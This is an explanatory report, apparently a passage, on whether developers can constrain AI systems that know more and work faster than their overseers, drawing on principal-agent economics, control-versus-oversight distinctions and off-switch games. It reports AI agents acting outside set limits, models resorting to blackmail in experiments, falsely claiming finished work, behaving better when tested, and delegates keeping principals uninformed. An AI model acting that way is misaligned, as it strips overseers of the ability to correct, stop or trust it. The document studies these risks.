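# Can Developers Constrain AI Systems That Know More and Have More Resources Than They Do?

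## Who is meant to constrain an AI system, and what stands in the way

Constraining an AI system means preventing, noticing, correcting or stopping what it does against the wishes of its overseers, the people or bodies whose job is to judge, correct or stop it. This work falls first to the system's developers, meaning whoever builds and runs it. Ordinary software is routinely constrained because the engineers who write it can read it, test it and switch it off. AI systems are harder to constrain because they learn their behaviour from data, and by late 2026 the best of them ran in enough copies to outnumber their overseers, worked faster and did better on some tasks. Some writers argue that these differences will defeat any developer, however skilled and well-meaning. Others propose ways to offset them, from mathematical proof to outside audits.

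### How a system comes about, and where a developer can step in

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. It is a neural network, a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values. Developers first adjust those values until the network predicts large amounts of text well. They then train it further by reinforcement learning, letting it attempt tasks and strengthening the behaviour that earns a reward. For code, the reward can come from an automatic test. Where no such test exists, people have to judge the behaviour. In *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates*, Tallinn and Ngo describe one way to do this, called reward modelling. People evaluate samples of the system's behaviour, and the training software infers from their verdicts what to reward. Engineers used this method to teach a simulated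 robot to do a backflip, which people can judge but not easily demonstrate.

Training of this kind can fail even when everyone involved is careful. The reward may not capture what its designers wanted, so the system scores well without doing the job. Even if the reward is right, the system may learn a different goal that correlated with the reward during training but no longer does later.

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks over many steps using tools such as code, files and the web. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) opens with an example. In 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, had the model run an office vending machine, with instructions to choose stock, set prices and turn a profit. Claude found suppliers for the drinks people wanted, but by the end of the month it had lost money, mostly by selling metal cubes below cost and giving discounts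 to employees who asked. A later version, with better tools and a second agent acting as chief executive, did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. Gardhouse and colleagues stress that no single wrong output accounts for the result. The problem developed over many small decisions, and an overseer who checks answers one at a time would struggle to see it.

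Developers can intervene at several stages between the first training run and everyday use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) groups these interventions by stage. During research, a model runs in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. When staff start to use it inside the company, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and monitors it closely. OpenAI adds further safeguards against misuse when it releases the model to the public. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), training takes place offline and halts automatically if monitoring finds that a model has reached the internet. For research workloads, OpenAI also has a mechanism that cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. That limit doesn't include the time people need to notice a problem and decide to give the order.

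A developer can also choose not to proceed with a system. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation to continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence like those other safety-critical industries use, though the paper grants that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but staff still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

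### One engineer, one team, one company

An "individual developer" can be a person, a group or a firm, and their powers differ considerably. For example, a wholesale bakery with a dozen staff might use an AI agent to maintain its web shop's code, pay suppliers and keep the books. The freelance engineer who set up the agent can read some of its code, limit which passwords it has and switch it off, but has perhaps one day a week for the job. A team at a software firm built the accounting product on another company's model, and its members can share the reviewing, write tests and monitor the product around the clock. The company that trained the model can also retrain it, hold back a release or hire a hundred more reviewers, but it cannot decide what its competitors do.

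The European Union's AI Act, the subject of *Regulating AI Agents*, divides duties along similar lines among the provider of the model, the provider of the system and the deployer who uses the system. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that AI agents widen the existing differences in what these parties know. The bakery doesn't know how the model was trained to behave as it does, and the AI company can't see the bakery's invoices. The person best placed to turn the system off may therefore be the least able to judge when to do so.

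### Control and oversight

The four tasks of constraining an AI system have different requirements. Preventing means blocking an unwanted action beforehand, as the bakery does when it withholds the password to its savings account, and it works even if nobody is watching. Noticing means finding out that something unwanted is happening or has happened. Correcting means undoing the harm or changing the system so that the harm does not recur, and stopping means halting the system in mid-task. People must notice a fault before they can correct it or stop the system because of it.

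Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish control from oversight, which policy documents often blur. They define control as "ex-ante or real-time, and operational rather than policy or governance", meaning that it acts on the system itself, before or during what the system does. Oversight comes afterwards or works through policy and governance. A spending limit inside the bakery's payment software is control, and the bookkeeper's monthly review of payments is oversight. The owner's policy that large payments need a second signature is also oversight, but it prevents nothing until the software enforces it. Manheim and Homewood hold that oversight aimed at prevention always needs control to carry it out.

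The boundary between control and oversight depends on how the system is described. Their example is a factory line with a human inspector at the end. The inspector controls what leaves the factory if considered part of the line, but oversees the machines' finished work if considered outside it.

Control and oversight also fail for different reasons. Control requires either defining in advance what the system may do or having a person who can judge in real time. It works well for medical infusion pumps because engineers can fix the permitted doses and flow rates. It does not suit an agent with an open-ended job. Manheim and Homewood argue that existing methods cannot provide adequate controls where the context shifts or the scope of action is unbounded. Oversight depends above all on being able to detect failures. Manheim and Homewood point to the changes that language models make to complex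 software. Tests and formal proofs can check these changes, but watching them in real time accomplishes little because even the software's developers often do not understand what a change will do.

When there is no better measure, the two authors suggest multiplying three rates: coverage, detection and remediation. Suppose the bakery's bookkeeper checks half of the agent's payments, spots four in five of the bad ones she checks, and recovers the money for half of those she spots. She then corrects 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 20%, of the bad payments. If she spotted every bad payment she checked, the figure would rise only to 25%.

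### Three gaps between system and overseer

An information gap exists when the system has information relevant to a decision that its overseer lacks. The bakery's agent has read three years of emails, invoices and server logs. The owner receives a request to approve a new bank account for the flour supplier. The request is based on an email, a bounced payment and a changed address on a website, but the owner sees only one line and a button. She can't tell from this whether approving the account would fund a fraud or refusing it would leave the bakery without flour.

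A resource gap exists when the system has more working time, copies, speed or computing power than its overseer. For example, ten copies of the agent could make 300 changes to the web shop's code overnight. If the freelancer can review 15 changes in a working day, reviewing them all would take 20 working days.

A capability gap exists when the system is better than its overseer at the task the overseer has to judge. One of the 300 changes is a new routine for calculating tax on deliveries abroad. The freelancer has all the code and a free week, but he still can't tell whether the routine is right because he doesn't know what mistakes an expert would look for.

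The gaps often occur together, but a remedy for one can leave another untouched or make it worse. Forwarding every email to the owner narrows her information gap but gives her more than she has time to read. Nine more freelancers would get through the 300 changes much sooner, but if none of them understands foreign sales tax, the routine goes out unchecked. Manheim and Homewood observe that in human review generally, another round can make up for reviewers who slip, but not for reviewers who lack the understanding to recognise the failure.

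### How capable systems were in late 2026

The best-known measure of AI capability over longer tasks comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that a model is expected to complete half the time. When *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure, the best models had a horizon of about an hour, and that figure was doubling roughly every seven months. In May 2026, METR's running record of results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warned that the existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added tasks that would take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's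 *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, though models remained weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding.

A time horizon describes how difficult a task is, not how long an agent works unattended. METR notes that agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. The human comparison is a skilled professional new to the project, closer to the bakery's freelancer in the first week than to someone who has run its systems for years. The lengths of the horizons are less certain than the trend. In a reanalysis that accounted for uncertainty in the human times, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in the human times could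 shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Models perform more unevenly on real work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks to do with inference, the running of a finished model. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such company data with horizons projected from the same models' benchmark scores. At 80% success, the projected horizons were 33 times longer than what OpenAI measured in its own work and 41 times longer than Google's figure. Naam concludes that the charts mislead, but a narrower reading fits the evidence better. Benchmarks favour self-contained tasks with a clear test of success, and much office work has neither quality. METR's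 own results support this reading. According to Newsroom America, its staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So models were strongest on well-specified work with checkable answers, and people still did better on some questions of judgement. The bakery's agent may well do better than the freelancer on the tax routine and make a mistake about the flour supplier on the same night.

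### Principals and delegates

People have always handed work to others who know more about it. Economists call the party who hands over a task the "principal" and the party who carries it out the "agent", but this report calls the second party the "delegate" and keeps "agent" for AI agents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) starts from Michael Jensen and William Meckling's classic 1976 account of the burdens of delegation when the two parties differ in interests or information. The principal puts effort into monitoring and the delegate puts effort into giving assurances, but some loss remains because the delegate's decisions still depart from those the principal would have made.

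Hidden information is what the delegate knows but the principal doesn't. Hidden action means that the principal sees the results but not the steps that led to them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* illustrates both with an AI agent that does a company's purchasing. The agent reads a vendor's web page that its principal never sees and might have distrusted. The principal sees forty orders but not the reasoning behind them. Giving such an agent more freedom saves the principal reviewing time but increases the losses the principal fails to catch. The bakery's owner makes this tradeoff whenever she raises the amount the agent may pay without asking.

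*Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) notes that an AI delegate's capabilities, knowledge and objective may all be private to it. The paper also notes that a principal can enforce some limits on an AI by technical means, which employers of people can seldom do. For example, a bakery cannot stop a dishonest bookkeeper from remembering an account number, but it can deny an AI agent any connection to the account.

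The economic theory fits AI imperfectly. A principal usually relies on a list of authorised actions, a duty to report, and constraints that allow the principal to detect and correct deviations. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) finds that this vocabulary carries over well to AI, but that the theory behind it was built for delegates who pursue their own interests under a contract. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) says that most present-day AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but that this will probably change once agents act for many parties who don't know one another's aims. Even when an agent has no hidden agenda, hidden information can do damage. If the purchasing agent trusts a misleading vendor page, the company pays for the wrong goods even though the agent has deceived nobody.

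Tallinn and Ngo describe the delegate a developer would want, which tries to do only what its principal intends, within the scope of the task, and never does anything it has been explicitly told not to do. They do not expect training alone to produce such a delegate, and argue that people will have to keep monitoring and evaluating these systems, which will somewhat limit the systems' autonomy. It is an open question how many AI agents a human expert can oversee reliably, without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate, and *Intelligent AI Delegation* considers it crucial to answer.

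## The argument that capable systems outgrow their developers

Some writers argue that developers will fail to constrain sufficiently capable AI systems however skilled the developers are, because of what the systems are like and how people use them. The argument has taken several forms since 1960. Its premises and conclusion are roughly these:

1. The information, resource and capability gaps between AI systems and their overseers will widen. (Empirical.)
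2. Developers train behaviour into a system instead of writing it line by line, so some of what the system does will depart from what they want. (Empirical.)
3. To constrain a system, an overseer must either set limits beforehand that cover the harmful cases, or judge what the system is doing in time to act. (Conceptual: this follows from what constraining means.)
4. As the gaps widen, limits set beforehand miss more of the harmful cases or block more of the useful ones, and human judgements come later and are wrong more often. (Empirical.)
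5. Developers and their customers will keep giving systems more to do, because a system that outperforms people is most valuable where people cannot easily do the work themselves. (Empirical.)
6. Help from tools, other AI systems and outside institutions will not grow fast enough to make up the difference. (Empirical.)

The conclusion of the argument is that, at some level of capability, developers will fail to prevent, notice, correct or stop some behaviour that matters and that they do not want.

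Evidence could overturn any of the five empirical premises. The conclusion is also not a prediction of catastrophe. The amount of harm depends on what the system does wrong and what people have given it control over.

The argument applies even to careful, well-intentioned developers, since care and skill would only delay their failure. Even if the bakery's freelancer studies foreign sales tax at weekends, he must still approve or refuse a tax routine whose faults he may not recognise. He could refuse everything he doesn't understand, but then the bakery would have little reason to run the agent.

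### Wiener and Samuel in 1960

Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, attacked the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. He granted that people can perhaps understand any machine they build, sooner or later. But the machine may finish its task before they do, and then human criticism is "ineffective until long after it is relevant". A driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall even though the brakes work. This can happen with a machine that is faster than people at the task but no more intelligent.

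Wiener also saw that an off switch is not enough, because an overseer may lack the information to tell when a machine needs stopping. He compared such an overseer to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because they cannot sense their body's position.

Wiener's main evidence was a program for playing checkers (draughts), developed at IBM. Programs of this kind gave each possible move a score, a weighted sum of quantities such as the pieces gained and how freely the remaining pieces could move, and played the move with the highest score. Between games, the learning version compared the games it had won with those it had lost and adjusted the weights. After 10 to 20 hours, it could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener concluded that such machines escape the "completely effective control" of their makers. This goes too far, because the programmer wanted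 a program that wins and could switch it off at any time. The program shows only that a person can write every rule by which a machine learns and still not foresee its moves.

Another of Wiener's examples is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner is bankrupted by a huge stock of unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. A monthly stock count would have saved the owner, so the example illustrates the danger of badly chosen goals more than the danger of speed. Wiener also concluded that if people cannot interfere efficiently with a machine once it is running, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want.

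Arthur Samuel, who wrote the IBM checkers program, replied in the same journal, *Science*, that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the core of the reply. Samuel wrote that a machine has no will and that, barring malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that its apparent intentions are the programmer's own, or subsidiary ones it derives from them by following the programmer's rules.

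Samuel was explaining where a machine's aims come from, while Wiener was asking whether people can follow what it does in time to intervene. A program with no will of its own can still fill a warehouse with bottles. Samuel's "subsidiary" intentions also matter far more now than they did in 1960. The engineers behind a frontier model write its training procedure, and the model's behaviour emerges from that procedure. Supplying everything that training uses doesn't help people predict the resulting behaviour.

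Samuel (1981) returned to the subject in draft comments for the mathematician P. R. Masani. He called Wiener's later concern about automation almost paranoid and judged the fears "largely unjustified". He also granted that computers had gone well beyond what Wiener had expected in the early 1950s, and thought that Wiener would have worried more had he foreseen it. Computers had become enormously faster over two decades without people losing control of them, which supports Samuel's view and counts against the idea that speed alone is enough for machines to escape their developers' control. But people had written nearly all of those programs line by line, so the comparison is a weaker guide to systems that learn their behaviour. Wiener was also less fatalistic than Samuel made him sound. He described how people can fall behind their machines, but did not claim that this was inevitable for careful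 people. In an interview, U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he said that the danger of machines getting the upper hand "is essentially intellectual laziness".

### The dispute over delegation

Economists have studied for decades what happens when a delegate knows more than its principal. In 2019 the economist Robin Hanson drew on this work to respond to Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who had described how people could gradually lose control of AI. In Christiano's scenario, machine learning makes it much easier to pursue goals that are easy to measure, such as profit or a low number of complaints, and these measures gradually diverge from what people care about. Some systems also come to seek influence for its own sake, and people eventually can't take that influence back.

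Hanson (2019), in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, treated this as a claim about delegation. A delegate can earn "agency rents", meaning extra pay or advantage, when its principal and its rivals can't see everything it knows and does. The principal may also get less of what she wanted. Hanson thought it plausible that both losses grow roughly in step with the amount of work delegated. Suppose the bakery's agent produces $100,000 of value a year and the owner loses 10% of that to decisions she wouldn't have made, leaving her $90,000. If a more capable agent produces $200,000 and the share lost stays the same, she keeps $180,000. The better agent would leave her worse off than before only if the share lost rose above 55%. Hanson read Christiano as predicting something far more extreme, and knew of nothing in the research on delegation to support it.

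According to Hanson, economists' research on delegation has found many things that make it harder, including hidden information, hidden actions, results that are hard to measure, and delegates who are hard to replace or can easily coordinate with one another. Greater intelligence is not one of the factors he lists. Most of the economists' models assume perfectly rational delegates and still find only modest losses. Hanson asked readers to picture a twelve-year-old king or queen choosing ministers to run the kingdom. He wrote that it is far from obvious that the child does worse by choosing abler ministers, and he suspected the opposite. He placed the burden of argument on anyone who thinks AI delegates are radically different.

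Hanson's claim is about smarter delegates "all else equal", but in practice greater capability may change the other factors on his list. For instance, a more expert agent may write tax code with faults the freelancer cannot see, and ten copies of one model may coordinate more easily than ten competing bookkeepers. Greater intelligence could therefore make delegation harder even if it is harmless in itself.

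In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...*, AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong (2019) pointed to two child monarchs betrayed by those who were meant to serve them. Richard III, the protector of Edward V of England, deposed him and probably killed him. In Siam, the chief administrator of Ayutthaya removed its ten-year-old king, Athitayawong, after 36 days. Economists rarely study such betrayals and mostly look at delegates who work under strong institutions, where courts and rivals punish the worst abuses. Armstrong argued that Hanson's reassurance depends entirely on such institutions, and that nobody can count on them to detect and punish abuses by powerful AI systems.

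A list of deposed child rulers proves little by itself. One reader commented on Armstrong's post that child rulers should be compared with adult ones. If ministers deposed both at the same rate, the gap in wisdom between ruler and minister would seem to make no difference. Armstrong didn't give these rates, but his point about enforcement doesn't depend on them, since one deposed king is enough to show that a delegate can overthrow the ruler, not just cheat on a contract.

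The economic models typically assume that a court will enforce any lawful agreement. This is reasonable while AI systems are no more capable than the people and institutions that deal with them, and it might hold for longer if other AI systems did the enforcing. People might also stop using systems that they couldn't hold to an agreement, but only if they found out in time and could still do without them.

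The models have two other limits that are more relevant to the capability gap. First, they seldom include a principal who reasons less well than the delegate. By early 2020, an extensive search that included asking several contract theory specialists had found only two papers that did. Economists more often study the reverse, such as a large firm that exploits its customers' mistakes. Second, a model in which every delegate is already perfectly rational cannot show what happens when delegates become smarter. The lack of a finding that smarter delegates do more harm may therefore only mean that hardly any researchers have studied the question.

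The models also tend to assume that the principal knows every action available to the delegate but can't see which one it takes. Many fears about AI concern actions that nobody thought of. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a machine that is told to reverse the acidification of the oceans. It develops a catalyst that does this but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. A model in which the principal already knows about the catalyst excludes this kind of accident by assumption. A few economists have built models with unaware principals. In one, an employee can raise short-term results at the expense of the employer's future profits, and the employer loses because it doesn't know this is possible. The result follows almost directly from the assumption, so it doesn't show how often developers overlook something important. Defenders of the economic approach answer that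 real principals are often unaware of what their delegates could do, and that economists would have had good reason to study this if it caused a large share of failures.

Christiano's scenario was also misunderstood. He thinks it could happen even if AI systems earned only ordinary agency rents. They could use those rents to build up influence and do damage later, outside the work people had hired them to do. If a bookkeeper bought a gun with honestly earned wages and shot the bakery's owner, the harm would not appear in any measure of agency rents.

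Hanson is right that nobody has shown that intelligence by itself makes a delegate worse, and that anyone who predicts disaster must explain how it would come about. Competition may also help, because rival delegates keep rents down and a company can copy an AI system far more cheaply than it can train another accountant. But his critics are right that the economic literature gives little reason for confidence when a principal is weaker than her delegate, can't list its options and has no court to appeal to. A general theory of delegation can't settle whether developers are in that position, because the answer depends on facts about AI systems.

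### How much power people hand over

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think comparing human and machine intelligence is the wrong place to start. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep control of, and argue that this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations even when AI is far more advanced, and controlling AI to make up a growing share of people's jobs. They leave "superintelligence" out of this forecast because they consider the concept, as usually defined, incoherent.

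*AI as Normal Technology* bases its case on the difference between capability, which is what a system can do, and power, which is what it can bring about in the world. Power depends largely on the access and authority that people grant. The bakery's agent could understand tax better than any accountant and still have no access to the savings account. The paper therefore lists many controls that don't require a person to match the system's reasoning, including audits, monitoring, automatic cut-outs, mathematical proofs that a program meets its specification, and least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the access its present task needs.

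Withholding power is a good answer to the claim that greater capability must defeat the overseer, but a weaker answer to the premise that people will keep handing over more of it. An agent with no access to a bakery's money can't steal it, but it can't pay the flour supplier either. Most of a capable agent's value comes from work that requires real access, so a developer who relies on withholding power must keep refusing offers that look profitable.

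In 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic acted outside the limits their developers had set, in several widely publicised incidents. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, concluded that known methods would have prevented the most prominent incident. But they rejected the view, common among security specialists, that companies need only apply decades-old security practice. They wrote that controlling AI agents "is not a solved problem", and that developers will keep up with more capable agents only if they invest enough in controlling them. They called for research into better methods, work to turn existing research into usable tools, and organisational changes so that companies adopt them.

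They also admitted that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they had underestimated how quickly systems could improve in fields such as cybersecurity because they gave too little weight to how uneven AI capabilities are. In 2025 they held that control needed no technical breakthroughs. Their position has moved noticeably since then, though they remain cautiously optimistic that control can keep pace.

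Kapoor and Narayanan think the incidents also support their claim that AI's dangers will emerge gradually enough for society to respond. The agents' behaviour became public while they were still far from causing serious harm and were poor at hiding their traces. This is somewhat reassuring, but the evidence is biased towards their claim, because an agent that hid its traces well would not appear among the publicised incidents. The incidents add little to the argument that even careful developers must fail, because if known methods would have stopped the most prominent one, ordinary negligence is enough to explain it.

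The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from superintelligent AI, is much more pessimistic about the present. MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* argues that companies "grow" their models by automated processes and can then only patch faults one at a time, with little insight into the causes. Its leading example is Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In 2025 xAI instructed Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them, and Grok went on to call itself "MechaHitler" and post antisemitic remarks. Musk said he had tried and failed to fix such behaviour through the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, and that the problem lay in the model itself.

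MIRI also cites other kinds of evidence. One analysis of millions of conversations conservatively estimated that about 76,000 a day had severe potential to distort a user's grasp of reality. In experiments, models from every developer tested sometimes resorted to harmful acts such as blackmail when those were the only way to achieve their goals. A researcher who reviewed current models in 2026 found that they regularly oversell their work and claim to have finished when they have not. Models can also often detect when someone is testing them, and they behave better when they do.

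This is strong evidence that training produces behaviour developers don't want, but most of it is weaker evidence that they can't notice or stop that behaviour. The blackmail experiments used artificial scenarios that left the models few other options. MIRI's report that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 was unusually deceptive relies on tests by Anthropic and an outside evaluator, so people did notice in that case. The finding about tests is the most worrying, because a good result is less reassuring if the model behaves differently in real use. "Very limited" fairly describes developers' ability to shape exactly how a model behaves, but MIRI's evidence doesn't show that their ability to withhold access or switch a model off is also very limited.

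### When checks fail together

Society constrains experts whose work few people can follow, usually through several overlapping checks. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), Tony Rost, who directs an organisation that studies the governance of advanced AI, asks what makes these checks work and whether they would survive a much larger gap between overseers and those they oversee. He considers a hypothetical AI system with limited authority inside a government, overseen by legislatures, courts and citizens. But he expects part of the analysis to apply wherever the gap between a system and its overseers grows faster than the tools for understanding the system improve.

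Central banks are his clearest example of a knowledge gap that institutions can manage. Central bankers know more about monetary policy than the politicians who appoint them, but legislators can still compare inflation with the target, read the minutes of the bank's meetings, question its governor with help from their own economists, and choose someone else when the term ends. Even if the bank's reasoning is hard to follow, the governor still has to testify and the appointment still expires.

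Rost calls a gap of this kind "bounded". A gap becomes "radical" when the overseers can no longer independently evaluate the delegate's work well enough to keep the checks working. All of the checks, though seemingly separate, rely on that ability. Published reasons are then of little use and questioning fails, because the overseers can't assess what they are told. The power to punish is also in doubt, since the overseers may not know when to use it and the system may be able to evade it.

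If three reviewers each miss one bad decision in five, for unrelated reasons, all three will miss a given bad decision only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they always miss the same decisions, the figure is 20%, or 25 times as high. Adding a fourth reviewer who also misses those decisions would not lower it.

Rost also separates reasoning that people have not been able to inspect from reasoning they could not follow even with full access. His example of the first is COMPAS, a program that estimates whether offenders will commit further crimes. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use it in sentencing, with warnings about its limitations, although its maker kept the method secret. COMPAS is a simple statistical model, so people could have understood it if its maker had disclosed the method. Better tools might let people inspect the reasoning of some AI systems, but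 they would not help if that reasoning were beyond human understanding.

Part of Rost's conclusion is true by definition. If a gap counts as radical only once overseers can no longer judge well enough, checks that depend on their judgement will fail under a radical gap. Rost answers a related objection, that standards drawn from democratic theory were bound to condemn a superhuman authority, by showing that the same standards produce mixed results for human institutions. That doesn't show whether the gap is radical for any real AI system, or in which tasks. Checks can also fail together without a superhuman delegate. In the financial crisis of 2007–2008, which Rost discusses, fragmented supervision, thin capital requirements and the lack of system-wide oversight made one another worse, although the bankers were no more intelligent than their regulators.

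His account of how limits erode is more useful against the hope that people will simply withhold power. Legislators who see a system do well in one field may lawfully give it authority over another. In a crisis, the system may act beyond its mandate and win approval afterwards because it helped. Boundaries between fields are also vague, which gives a capable system reasons to cross them. Each extension can be sensible and properly authorised, as when the bakery's owner raises the agent's payment limit after a good month, but together the extensions can leave people with little practical control.

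The comparison with central banks has several limits. A parliament that distrusts a central bank's forecasts can hire economists with the same training as the bank's staff, but nobody can hire a person who matches a system that outperforms every person at the task. Outsiders can check inflation, which is a public figure, but much of an AI agent's work has no comparable measure. The US Federal Reserve normally holds eight scheduled meetings a year to set interest rates, so its overseers have weeks to consider each decision, while an agent may take thousands of steps in a night. A sufficiently capable system might also influence the measures people use to judge it, and Rost argues that the system may be the only party able to tell whether those measures still track what people care about.

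Rost thinks that an AI system can't be dismissed in the way an official can, which seems too strong, because a company can withdraw a model and bring back an earlier one, though it loses some capability. Developers also have powers that no parliament has over a central banker. They can cut a system off from the outside world, retrain it, or give a thousand copies of it the same decision under slightly different conditions and compare what they do. But comparing copies is less useful if the models can recognise a test, and the developer still needs some way to tell which answers are good.

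## How hidden information moves decisions to the system

The bakery's owner can reject any payment her AI agent proposes. But if she approves nearly all of them because the agent knows far more than she does, the agent in practice decides who gets paid. Economists explained in the 1990s how this happens with human subordinates, and researchers have since built similar models for AI. The models are simple enough to solve by hand, and their results depend heavily on their assumptions.

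### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. For example, a company's top executives have formal authority over its divisions but often approve whatever the divisions propose. A superior can always overrule a subordinate, but she holds back if he knows much more than she does and wants roughly the same things, because she would risk choosing something worse.

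In their model, a principal and a delegate face at least three projects that look identical at first. At least one would do serious damage, so neither party wants to pick blindly. Each tries to learn what the projects are worth. The principal succeeds with probability E and the delegate with probability e, and whoever fails learns nothing. If the principal succeeds, she picks her own favourite, whatever the delegate recommends. If only the delegate succeeds, he recommends his favourite and she approves it. If both fail, no project goes ahead. The delegate therefore decides with probability (1 − E)e.

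Suppose the bakery's owner can judge 5% of the agent's proposals for herself, and the agent understands 95% of them. Then E = 0.05 and e = 0.95, and the agent decides (1 − E) × e = 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, of cases. The owner decides 5%, and the rest lapse. If she could judge 10%, the agent would still decide 85.5%.

The cost to the owner depends on how far the two parties' aims agree. Aghion and Tirole measure this with a number α between 0 and 1. If the principal's favourite project is worth B to her, the delegate's favourite is worth αB to her on average. Before subtracting the cost of her own research, she can expect

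EB + (1 − E)eαB.

The owner gets about 86% of B when α = 0.9 and about 32% when α = 0.3. She would get only 5% if she refused everything she had not understood. So even with a poorly matched agent, approving blindly is her best choice, and telling her to be more careful would not change that.

Her right to overrule the agent matters only when both know what the projects are worth and they disagree. They both know this in 4.75% of cases (0.05 × 0.95). With α = 0.3 and both parties' efforts held fixed, keeping the final say is worth about 3% of B to her.

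The owner also has less reason to study a better agent's proposals. She gains (1 − αe)B from each additional case she understands. With α = 0.9, that gain falls from 55% of B when the agent understands half the cases to 14.5% when it understands 95%. In the model, a sensible owner therefore looks less closely as her agent improves, and so loses more of her real authority.

The delegate may also have a reason to keep the principal uninformed, since a principal who knows more can overrule him more often. In the model, the delegate gains from informing the principal only if her favourite project gives him more than a fraction e of the benefit he would get from his own favourite. At e = 0.95, he gains only if their aims agree almost perfectly. This result assumes that the delegate is self-interested, which an AI agent may not be.

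The model also assumes that the delegate's favourite project always does the principal some good. If it could ruin her, blind approval might be worse than refusal. Aghion and Tirole note that in that case an uninformed principal can still use her formal authority by withholding approval until the delegate proves that his proposal is not the harmful one. This requires that she can check the evidence he gives her. For instance, the bakery's owner could refuse every new bank account until the supplier confirms it by telephone.

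Aghion and Tirole also see a benefit in the loss of control, because a subordinate who expects his boss to overrule him puts less effort into finding good projects. That benefit may be smaller with an AI agent, whose effort depends largely on its training and its computing budget. Aghion and Tirole had little systematic evidence on real authority, which is hard to measure. For example, a boss may rarely overrule her subordinate only because he drops proposals he expects her to refuse.

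Researchers have begun to apply the distinction to AI. According to *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a system that chooses which options managers see and how to frame the tradeoffs can gain real authority even though they still sign off. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) argues that approval is meaningful only if the approver can inspect the evidence and the objections, request further checks and genuinely override the recommendation. Otherwise the approver may take the blame for results they could not control. Explanations and confidence scores are not enough, since they have not reliably improved the joint performance of people and AI.

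### Whether shared aims are enough

In Aghion and Tirole's model, if the principal and the delegate have exactly the same aims, the principal loses nothing by approving the delegate's choice. A developer might therefore hope that the information gap will stop mattering once the system has the right aims. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) say in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* that unequal information is harmless by itself if aims match and delegates report truthfully.

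AI agents end up with private information for several reasons. An agent can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and its supervisor does not automatically see what it has read. The agent's behaviour depends on internal values that are hard to interpret, and its supervisor sees only selected parts of its reasoning, or none of it.

LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that unequal information can lead a delegate to do something the principal does not want, even when both want exactly the same thing. LaCroix adds that both parties may see what happened and still be unable to prove it to a court or regulator.

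Researchers can test the dispute with "off-switch games", mathematical models in which a human and an AI share one goal. The games address the worry that almost any goal gives a machine some reason to avoid being switched off, which Stuart Russell put as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues published the original game in 2017. According to *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the game grew out of the idea of an AI assistant whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences, which it has to learn from human behaviour.

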